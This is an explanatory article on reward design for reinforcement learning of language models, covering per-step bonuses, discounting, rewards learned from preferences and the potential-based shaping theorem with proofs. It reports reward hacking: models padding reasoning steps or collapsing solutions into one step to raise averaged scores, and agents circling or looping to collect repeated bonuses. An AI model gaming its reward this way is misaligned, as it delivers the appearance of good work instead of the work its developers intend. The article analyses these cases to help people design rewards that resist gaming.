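# When per-token and per-step rewards leave response length alone: potential-based shaping and discounting

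## How rewards add up over a generated response

In reinforcement learning for large language models, the model writes a response to a prompt, a grader scores the response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a test suite. In the simplest set-up, it gives a single score at the end. Many developers add smaller scores for individual tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) or individual steps of reasoning.

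The training objective sums the per-token or per-step rewards, and the model determines how many tokens or steps it writes. A scoring scheme meant to teach good reasoning can therefore end up rewarding length or brevity. Knowing whether an added reward changes which behaviour scores best is not enough to determine whether the original scoring already favoured short or long responses.

### Text generation as a decision process

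The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each move. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps text generation onto it. The state is the prompt plus every token the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the state. An episode is one full response, which ends when the model writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

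A *policy* assigns a probability to every possible next action in each state. Here the language model is the policy. For agents that browse the web or run code, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) instead treats a whole turn as the action, and the environment's reply is then partly unpredictable. A "step" can therefore mean a token, a reasoning step or a turn, depending on which unit receives the reward.

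The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a response, with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return.

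In most classic reinforcement-learning problems, the environment determines the episode length $T$ by ending the episode when the agent reaches the goal, fails, or runs out of moves. In text, as Yang and colleagues point out, the policy determines the length, so training can change it. If every step earns 0.01 regardless of content, a response of 100 steps collects 1 and a response of 1,000 steps collects 10. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect deliberately. It assigns every token the same small negative reward, so the return depends only on the remaining length, and trains a model to predict that return to estimate how much text is still to come.

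Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting, and that developers rarely explore other values. A task that could go on forever needs $\gamma < 1$ to keep the sum of rewards finite, but a response with a maximum length does not. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026) also define an undiscounted process, in which every reward before the last step is zero.

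One exception is *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025), which uses discounting to shorten reasoning. Another is *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines about training a small model on a larger model's token-by-token grades. It sets the discount factor to zero, so each token is credited only with its own grade, and reports that higher values brought no improvement in practice.

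### Outcome rewards, dense rewards and the problem of credit

An *outcome reward* comes once, at the end, for the whole response. If it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma = 1$, the expected return is the probability of success. A *dense reward* comes at many or all steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish two kinds of dense reward within the same decision process: one at the boundary of each reasoning step, which may span many tokens, and one at every token.

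Developers want dense rewards because an outcome reward gives so little information about what went right or wrong within a response. This *credit assignment* problem gets worse with length, because one bit of feedback, correct or incorrect, has to cover the whole response. Zhang puts a typical response at around 500 tokens for easy mathematics and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems; the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the AIME 2025 competition. Agents routinely run to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens. Thinking Machines compares learning from an outcome reward to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out the result of each game but not which moves decided it.

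Common algorithms spread the single score evenly. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to one prompt, compares each response's reward with the rest of the group, and gives every token in a response the same *advantage*, which is the token's weight in the update. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) show the reverse case, in which a response makes a mistake, later corrects it and reaches the right answer. Equal credit reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Zhang concedes that this crude approximation works for shorter responses.

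Exploration is also a problem. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially as the chain of reasoning grows. If every sampled response fails, all of them receive an outcome reward of zero, whether they are nearly correct or nonsensical, while scores for partial progress can separate the two.

The drawback is that somebody has to specify those scores well. Yang and colleagues warn that each extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit, so a sparse reward is harder to game. Assigning credit more finely does not always require a finer reward. Manvi and colleagues keep the outcome reward and train a separate value function to estimate the expected outcome from each partial response. Those estimates make each token's advantage more precise without changing the objective, provided that the extra information the value function sees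 is independent of the token being judged, given the text so far. Summed rewards cause length problems by changing what the policy maximises, which this method is not meant to do.

### Three strategies for one prompt

A small example makes it easier to see what an added reward does. Suppose a model can answer a certain prompt in three ways, with the length counted in reasoning steps:

| Strategy | Steps | Probability of success | Expected return (outcome reward of 1, γ = 1) |
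|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 30, mostly padding | 0.7 | 0.7 |

B is best. The six steps it adds to A's raise the chance of success by 0.1, perhaps because they include a check of the result. C takes twenty more steps than B and does worse.

In this example, these three strategies are the only policies available. An unrestricted policy would write the correct answer every time, and there would be nothing to compare. Ayoub and colleagues also restrict the set of policies in their analysis, as a simplified model of the policies that training adjusts in practice.

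### Policy-invariant and length-neutral

The term *policy-invariant* goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who asked in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy. An added reward is policy-invariant, relative to a base objective, if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The base objective is the objective before the addition, including its discount factor.

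The definition requires only that the top of the ranking stay the same. In the example, an added reward that swapped A and C but kept B first would count as policy-invariant, though a model that never quite learns B might then drift towards padding. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed, gives a stronger guarantee. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their 1999 paper, notes that this shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so near-optimal policies also keep their places in the ranking.

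The second term, *length-neutral*, describes a whole objective rather than an addition to one. An objective is length-neutral if any two responses with the same outcome reward get the same return, whatever their lengths. An undiscounted outcome reward is length-neutral because the return is the outcome reward. Training on a length-neutral objective can still change response length. For example, B is two and a half times as long as A, but a length-neutral objective still ranks B first because B succeeds more often.

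Adding a term to the reward can change which strategy is optimal even if the resulting objective is length-neutral. An artificial example is to start with the undiscounted outcome reward and subtract twice its value at the last step. Two responses with the same outcome still get the same return, but a correct answer now earns −1, so C, the least reliable strategy, ranks highest.

Dividing the summed step scores by the number of steps stops the reward from growing with length, but it can still change which strategy is optimal. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an average for agents that operate a computer. It rewards a whole run with a score for the run plus twice the mean of its step scores, so a longer run earns nothing merely for having more steps. But suppose a grader scores each step from 0 to 1, and the steps of A and B average 0.7 while C's average 0.95, since padding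 contains little that could be wrong. Adding the mean to the outcome reward gives A 1.5, B 1.6 and C 1.65. The optimum has moved from B to C, even though thirty further steps of the same padding would gain C nothing.

Padding can also raise the mean. A solution with three correct steps out of four averages 0.75, and adding sixteen trivially correct steps raises that to 19 out of 20, or 0.95. So an averaged reward is not length-neutral under the strict definition either, because two correct responses can get different returns, and adding steps is one way to get the higher return.

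This happens in real training runs. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on a reward that gave a weight of 0.4 to the share of steps a grader judged correct and 0.6 to the grader's verdict on the whole solution. Step counts climbed throughout training. On one problem, the solution grew from 19 steps to 39, with the model splitting basic additions into several intermediate calculations. This reward scheme also had the lowest accuracy of the four they compared. Dividing by length is evidently not a safe default. Another of the four schemes divided each step's reward by the number of steps before combining them, and without a further penalty, the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step.

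*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) observes that rewarding a milestone only once keeps the reward from accumulating repeatedly, but can still change which trajectories score best.

Changing the optimal policy can be an improvement, because policy invariance is only as valuable as the base objective it preserves. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, agents trained on the SeekJudge reward beat agents trained on the benchmark's own rule-based checks by 3.3 percentage points on held-out tasks. That comparison replaced the entire reward, so it cannot show what the averaged step scores contributed.

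This matters most for length when rewards are discounted. With $\gamma$ below 1, a correct answer at step $T$ is worth $\gamma^{T-1}$, so shorter correct responses earn more. At $\gamma = 0.95$, A overtakes B, by 0.69 to 0.57. Ayoub and colleagues construct a similar case in which two policies always succeed, in three or four steps, while a third stops after two steps and sometimes fails. If $\gamma$ is too low, the third policy has the highest return, so they want $\gamma$ close to 1.

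Adding any policy-invariant reward to the discounted objective leaves A optimal, because by definition such a reward does not change which policies are optimal. It therefore will not stop the model from cutting its reasoning short. The incentive for short answers comes from the base objective, and removing it requires changing $\gamma$ or the outcome reward.

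## Fixed bonuses and penalties for each step

The simplest dense reward is a constant $c$ given at every step, regardless of the step's content. A positive $c$ is a bonus and a negative $c$ is a penalty. Many developers include such a constant unintentionally, because any per-step score whose average is not zero contains one.

### The return with a constant added

Without discounting, a response of $T$ steps earns its outcome reward plus $cT$. A strategy that succeeds with probability $p$ therefore has an expected return of

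$$p + cT$$

For the three strategies in the running example, a constant of 0.02 in either direction gives these returns:

| Strategy | Steps | No constant | Bonus of 0.02 | Penalty of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| C | 30, mostly padding | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.10 |

The bonus makes C the best strategy, and the penalty puts A narrowly ahead of B.

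Two strategies tie when $p_1 + cT_1 = p_2 + cT_2$, which gives the tipping point:

$$c = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{T_2 - T_1}$$

B and C tie at a bonus of 0.2 divided by 20, or 0.01, and any larger bonus favours C. A and B tie at −0.1 divided by 6, a penalty of about 0.0167, and any larger penalty favours A. Between those two values B still ranks first, so the constant is policy-invariant for this set of strategies, although C overtakes A for second place at a bonus of about 0.004.

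The constant sets how much each step counts relative to success. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, an extra step is worth taking only if it raises the chance of success by at least one percentage point.

The safe range for a bonus depends on how much padding is possible. A response with C's success rate but 1,010 steps would beat B at any bonus above 0.0002. If the model can pad without losing accuracy, no positive constant is safe, because a copy of B with one harmless extra step succeeds just as often and earns $c$ more. Only a constant of zero is length-neutral, since any other value gives B and its longer copy different rewards.

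Any penalty favours the shortest of several equally accurate responses, which a developer may well want. But if the model can also give up after a single step, with no chance of success, a penalty above about 0.267 per step gives that option a higher expected reward than any of the three real attempts.

These thresholds are smaller when each step is a single token. If each reasoning step in the example took 50 tokens, the tipping point between B and C would fall from 0.01 per step to 0.0002 per token. Zhang reports shorter and longer responses to hard competition problems that differ by 20,000 tokens. Over that many tokens, a bonus of 0.00001 per token adds up to 0.2, which equals the difference in success between B and C.

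### Why it matters who ends the episode

If every response had exactly 30 steps, each strategy would gain $30c$ and their ranking would not change. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, state more generally that adding a constant to each step's reward does not change the optimal policies if, from any given state, all possible continuations have the same length. Tasks that never end also meet this condition. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the constant adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return.

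Adding a constant to each step's reward becomes harmful when the agent's actions determine when the episode ends. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If each step earns one point instead, the best policy avoids the goal forever.

Text generation belongs with the grid world, because the model decides when to stop. A maximum length keeps the total bonus finite, but the incentive to approach that maximum remains. (Discounting also limits the total, but a longer response still collects more of it.)

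In principle, the fix is to give every response the same total bonus or penalty. If the limit is $T_{\max}$ steps, a response that stops at step $T$ could receive the missing $c(T_{\max} - T)$ as a lump sum. Subtracting the whole $cT$ at the last step would work equally well, and a constant reward properly rewritten as potential-based shaping does this.

### Paying once and paying repeatedly

A developer who wants to encourage progress can reward a milestone once or reward every step that resembles progress. Suppose only C tries a second solution method, and trying one earns a one-time bonus of 0.25. C's return rises to 0.95, above B's 0.90.

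However, the milestone bonus can do only limited damage. It is worth 0.25 regardless of the response's length, so giving up more than 0.25 in success probability to reach it always lowers the expected reward. With a repeated bonus, the possible damage depends on the length limit. At 0.02 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps, the bonuses can total 20, which is twenty times the value of a correct answer.

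*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes reward functions that a language model wrote for a grid-world puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of these functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every move forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time, while agents trained on a hand-written reward solved it every time. The functions had a memory that lasted for the whole episode, so the language model could have made the function give the bonus only once.

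This problem is hard to detect automatically. The same paper uses a check that flags a training run when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. In a small test with three runs per setting, turning the check off raised the success rate on another puzzle from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had prompted the language model to rewrite reward functions that were working.

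### Evidence from agents and robots, 2014 to 2020

Researchers met this problem in games and robotics well before anyone trained reasoning models. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports some of the clearest experiments. Human trainers watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). A model learned to predict these signals, and the agent maximised the predicted reward.

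People who train agents tend to give more reward than punishment. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so in total, and the other gave equal amounts, even though some were teaching agents that played Tetris very badly.

Generous feedback varies, but its average is positive, which is enough to create what Knox and Stone call *positive circuits*, loops that return the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. With $\gamma = 1$, repeating such a loop forever yields infinite reward, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Text has no literal loops, because every new token changes the state, but padding that leaves the answer unchanged has the same effect until the response reaches its length limit.

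Knox and Stone first tested this on mountain car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used 19 reward models, each built from a different person's feedback. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 produced the worst possible score, with the car still short of the top at the 400-step limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. One weakness is that the trainers had been teaching an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have treated an agent that also took future reward into account differently.

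A second experiment removed that weakness by having new trainers teach agents in a small grid world, with the same discount factor during teaching and evaluation. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers tried to adapt by punishing more than they rewarded, but half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a positive circuit.

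Then Knox and Stone changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and the episode never ended. Success no longer depended much on the discount factor, as long as it was below 1, and the far-sighted setting of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Since the kind of feedback stayed the same, this is good evidence that the episode's ending caused the earlier failures.

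Adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged in an endless task, but an agent may never find that policy. In Knox and Stone's experiments, when the algorithm mostly updated its estimates for nearby states, generous feedback hurt performance even in the endless version, and the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise had raised the estimated value of familiar states above that of unvisited ones, which was still zero.

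*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same bias in a setting without human trainers. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1 that is higher when a move looks more like the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on $D$. One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so every extra step adds reward, which gives the agent a *survival bonus* for staying in the episode. Another, $\log D$, is always negative and pushes the agent to end the episode early.

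Kostrikov and colleagues work through a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Let $x$ be the reward for moving from 1 to 2 and $y$ the reward for the final move. The backward move earns roughly nothing, because the expert never makes it. The two returns are then

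$$\text{expert: } x + \gamma y \qquad\qquad \text{looping: } x + \gamma^2 x + \gamma^3 y$$

and the expert's route wins only if

$$x < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, y$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns a higher return than looping only if $x$ is less than about 2% of $y$. With the best possible discriminator for this case, $x$ is about 63% of $y$, far above that limit, so looping earns more. Without discounting, the expert's route earns more only if $x$ is negative, which is impossible under this formula.

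They also tested a constant reward by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move, so that each step earned the same positive amount and the agent received no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. Hopper mostly requires staying upright, so the reward's bias toward longer episodes looked like skill.

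The same formula failed to teach a simulated robot arm to reach a block in as few frames as possible from 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, which earlier methods had implicitly set to zero. With the learned reward, finishing can be worth more than continuing if the expert finishes quickly.

A reward formula that allows both signs still has this problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from an expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to finish early to avoid them.

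*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a diagnostic test. In its EarlyTerm tasks, the agent can move between two states until a ten-step limit or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. The best policy is to stay in the version where each step earns +1 and to leave in the version where each step earns −1. Of three GAIL implementations, two matched the expert in the +1 version but did worse than random in the −1 version, while the third succeeded only in the −1 version. An algorithm can therefore score well on a benchmark merely because its bias suits how the episodes end.

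### The missing constant in rewards learned from preferences

In all these cases, the bias came from a trainer's habits or a choice of formula. When a reward function is learned from human preferences, the usual method does not determine the constant.

In that method, a person compares two segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The standard model assumes that the choice depends on the summed reward of each segment:

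$$P(\text{segment 1 preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\text{segment 1}} r \;-\; \sum_{\text{segment 2}} r\right)$$

The logistic function converts the difference between the two sums into a probability. Adding $c$ to every reward raises each segment's sum by $c$ times its length. Researchers usually compare segments of equal length, so the additions cancel. Knox and colleagues point out that every value of $c$ then fits the preferences equally well, even with unlimited data. Yet $c$ can determine whether the agent gets more total reward by ending the episode or by prolonging it.

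The EarlyTerm tasks are an extreme case. Every step has the same true reward, so any two segments of equal length tie and comparing them provides no information. Freire and colleagues found that the preference-learning algorithm they tested kept its random initial reward throughout training. Some runs matched the expert by luck, and others did no better than chance.

Standard preference training for chat models mostly avoids this problem. The reward model scores a complete response, so each episode counts as a single step, and the unknown constant adds the same amount to every response. The problem arises if a developer applies a scorer trained on preference comparisons at every reasoning step or turn and adds up the results. Fitting summed scores to whole responses of different lengths would determine the constant, since the added amounts would no longer cancel, but the constant could then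 include any preference the raters had for long answers.

One common response is to force every episode to the same length. The documentation of imitation, a library for reward and imitation learning, warns against variable-length episodes under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", though it acknowledges that they tend to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. Other researchers normalise the learned rewards or penalise large weights. Either method in effect chooses a constant to add to each step's reward, but Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods do not discuss what that choice assumes about the people giving the preferences.

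They propose fixing the reward after termination at zero and including segments in which the episode ends early. Suppose one three-step segment ends after its first step, while another continues throughout. The constant now adds $c$ to the first and $3c$ to the second, so a preference between them gives information about $c$. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, the standard preference model did worse without such segments. With real human preferences, leaving them out caused a severe drop in performance.

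This is compatible with the finding of Kostrikov and colleagues, who got better results when they stopped setting the reward for having finished to zero. Both cases depend on how that reward compares with the reward for another step. In GAIL, the formula fixes the sign of the reward for another step, so the reward for having finished has to be adjustable. In preference learning, neither reward has a fixed level, so setting one to zero lets the data determine the other.

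Assigning zero to the time after an ending assumes that people giving preferences also treat that time as worth nothing. Knox and colleagues doubt that they always do. If finishing one task frees the agent for another useful one, a person may reasonably prefer the segment that ends sooner, and the learned reward will then misrepresent the reason for that preference. The zero also adds information about the task that the preferences do not contain.

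The remedy doesn't fully work either. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) considered people who judge a segment by how good its decisions were. The function learned from such preferences approximates how much worse each action is than the best one available. An exact version would give the best action zero and every other action a negative score, so no loop could have a positive total and summing the scores would be safe. But a learned version contains errors, and if they make any loop's total even slightly positive, the best policy under the summed scores never ends the episode, whereas it always does if every loop's total is negative.

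To test this, Knox and colleagues used each learned function both to choose the highest-scoring action in each state and to supply rewards to be summed. The two uses performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 grid-world runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the highest total reward from any loop correctly predicted which would do better. Segments that continue past the end of the episode reduced the errors, but a bias towards or against ending the episode often remained, and the researchers could not explain what determines its direction.

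## The potential-based shaping theorem

A bonus for progress looks safer than a bonus for every step, but it can fail in the same way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. For half of each circle it was approaching the goal and collecting reward, and the other half cost it nothing. (The retelling in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has the agent circling the goal instead.)

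*Shaping* means adding rewards to guide learning. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto warn against using rewards to teach an agent how to reach its goal, because the agent may achieve the rewarded subgoals without reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. Roughly, whenever the agent retreats, it loses the reward it gained for the corresponding advance.

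### A bicycle on a line

Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle example to four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal takes four moves and gives a total reward of 97.

With an added bonus of 3 for each forward move between the four positions, the straight ride earns 106. But a rider who goes back one position loses 1, then gains 2 by going forward again. Each detour therefore raises the return by 1, so the best plan is to keep making detours and never finish.

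The fix is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal a potential of 9, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move between positions still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3. The straight ride still earns 106. Every route from the first position to the goal earns 9 more than it did in the original task, so a detour lowers the total by 2, just as it did there.

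### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and let $F(s,a,s')$ be the reward that a developer adds to it. The added reward is *potential-based* if there is a function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, such that

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every move. Here $\gamma$ has to be the discount factor of the base objective. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such an $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, for any choice of $\Phi$. The potential may be a careful estimate of progress or a set of random numbers.

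With $\gamma = 1$, the theorem needs two more assumptions, because undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. There must be an absorbing end state, which the agent can never leave and which yields no reward. Every policy must also reach that state with probability 1 from any starting state. The bicycle on a line breaks the second assumption, since the rider can go back and forth forever. Text generation with a maximum length satisfies both.

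In a task that ends, the end state also needs a potential of zero. Without discounting, any value works if all end states share it, which is why the goal's potential of 9 caused no problem.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extended the theorem to several players with separate rewards. Potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

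### Proof by subtracting the potential

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best that can follow:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

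$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F(s,a,s')} + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

The term $\Phi(s')$ can go inside the maximum because it does not depend on $a'$. The quantity $Q^* - \Phi$ now appears on both sides, and the reward between them is $R + F$. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Under the theorem's assumptions it has only one solution, so the shaped task's optimal values are

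$$Q'^{*}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping therefore subtracts the same number from every action available in a state. Whichever action was best before is still best.

### Proof by cancelling terms

The other proof follows a single trajectory through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and adds up its discounted shaping rewards:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

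Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. What remains is the boundary term:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, this equals $-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. A language model starts from the prompt, so every response to that prompt receives the same total.

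In the running example without discounting, if the prompt has a potential of 0.5 and every finished response has a potential of zero, shaping lowers the expected returns of strategies A, B and C from 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. C receives thirty shaping rewards and A only four, but each set adds up to −0.5, whatever potentials the developer assigns to the steps in between.

This proof never mentions an optimal policy, so it applies to every policy $\pi$:

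$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s) \qquad\qquad Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A policy whose expected return is 0.02 below the best in the shaped task is therefore also 0.02 below the best in the original task.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $Q_\pi - V_\pi$, the advantage of each action, does not change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the properties of potential-based shaping. An algorithm that knew every advantage exactly would make the same updates with or without the shaping. The potential can help only an algorithm that must estimate advantages from limited experience.

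Skalse and colleagues also prove a converse. If a change to the reward shifts the return of every possible trajectory from the starting states by the same constant, the change must be potential-based, except on moves the agent can never make.

### What a loop can earn when rewards are discounted

People often summarise the theorem as "loops earn nothing". Without discounting, this is true of the shaping reward, because a loop ends at the potential where it began. With $\gamma$ below 1, a loop of $n$ steps from state $s$ earns a discounted total of

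$$\gamma^n\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = -(1-\gamma^n)\,\Phi(s)$$

This is positive whenever $\Phi(s)$ is negative, and many natural potentials are negative, such as minus the distance to a goal.

Suppose there are two positions, Far and Near, and a goal next to Near. Reaching the goal earns 1, other moves earn nothing, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let the potentials be −2 for Far, −1 for Near and 0 for the goal. The shaping rewards are then:

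- Far to Near: $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$
- Near to Far: $0.9 \times (-2) + 1 = -0.8$
- Near to the goal: $0 + 1 = 1$

Going from Far to Near and back earns $1.1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. The agent can collect this amount on every loop, although discounting makes each later reward smaller. Unlike in the bicycle example, looping doesn't increase the agent's total, because it delays the shaping rewards the agent has yet to collect. From Far, those are worth 2 in total. After a two-step delay, they are worth $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$, and adding the 0.38 from the loop brings the total back to 2.

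The table compares this with a plain bonus of 0.5 for each move towards the goal and no penalty for moving away. All routes start at Far.

| Route | Base return | With the plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.90 | 1.85 | 2.90 |
| One loop, then the goal | 0.73 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| Looping forever | 0.00 | 2.63 | 2.00 |

The plain bonus reverses the ranking. Potential-based shaping adds 2 to every route, including the endless one.

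Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, draws the same distinction. Individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but looping cannot raise any policy's shaped return relative to the original objective. If the base objective already rewards a loop, potential-based shaping does not remove that incentive.

A running total of shaping rewards can therefore be misleading. For example, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 at $\gamma = 0.99$ receives 0.1 at every step, which looks like a reward for padding. To check whether it is, a developer has to add up the discounted shaping rewards through the end of the episode.

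### Why no other form is always safe

The theorem also includes a necessity result. If no potential function produces the added reward $F$, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, no policy is optimal both with and without $F$.

A choice between two routes shows why. Suppose that in state $s$ the agent can end the episode immediately or go to state $u$ first and end it from there. The added rewards for the two routes are

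$$\text{direct: } F(s,\text{end}) \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } F(s,u) + \gamma F(u,\text{end})$$

If these totals are equal for every $s$ and $u$, then setting $\Phi(s) = -F(s,\text{end})$ and $\Phi(\text{end}) = 0$ gives $F(s,u) = \gamma\Phi(u) - \Phi(s)$, so $F$ is potential-based. So if $F$ is not potential-based, the totals differ for some $s$ and $u$. If the detour gets $\Delta$ more there, we can choose a base reward of $\Delta/2$ for the direct exit and zero for everything else. The direct exit is then better by $\Delta/2$ without $F$, but the detour is better by $\Delta/2$ with $F$.

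(This assumes that $F$ depends only on the two states. If it also treats two actions differently when both lead to the same next state, a base reward of half the difference reverses the choice between those actions.)

The simplest case is a constant bonus $c$ per step without discounting, where $\Delta = c$. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1, a constant bonus is harmless. It is also potential-based, because setting $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state gives $\gamma\Phi - \Phi = c$.

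Small practical adjustments can also make a shaping reward no longer potential-based. *Robusta* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to choose input features for a classifier, and its shaping reward for each choice is the resulting improvement in performance. If training goes badly, the paper suggests capping large improvements or multiplying the shaping reward by the logarithm of the number of features chosen so far, but only as a last resort, because the theorem's guarantee may no longer hold.

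Suppose a developer caps the reward for each change in potential at 0.1 in either direction, without discounting. A rise of 0.3 earns 0.1 if it happens in one step and 0.3 if the agent spreads it over three equal steps, so the cap rewards splitting the work into more steps. The agent can also gain 0.2 each time it goes around a loop, because it loses only 0.1 by falling 0.3 in one step and earns 0.3 by climbing back in three. The bicycle's reward had a more extreme version of this flaw, since it rewarded progress toward the goal and never penalized moving away.

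### What necessity leaves open

The necessity result means that any bonus that is not potential-based changes the best strategy in at least one task, though it may be harmless in others. In the running example, small enough constants left B as the best strategy, although no nonzero constant is potential-based there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that using another form requires assumptions about the base reward and the transitions.

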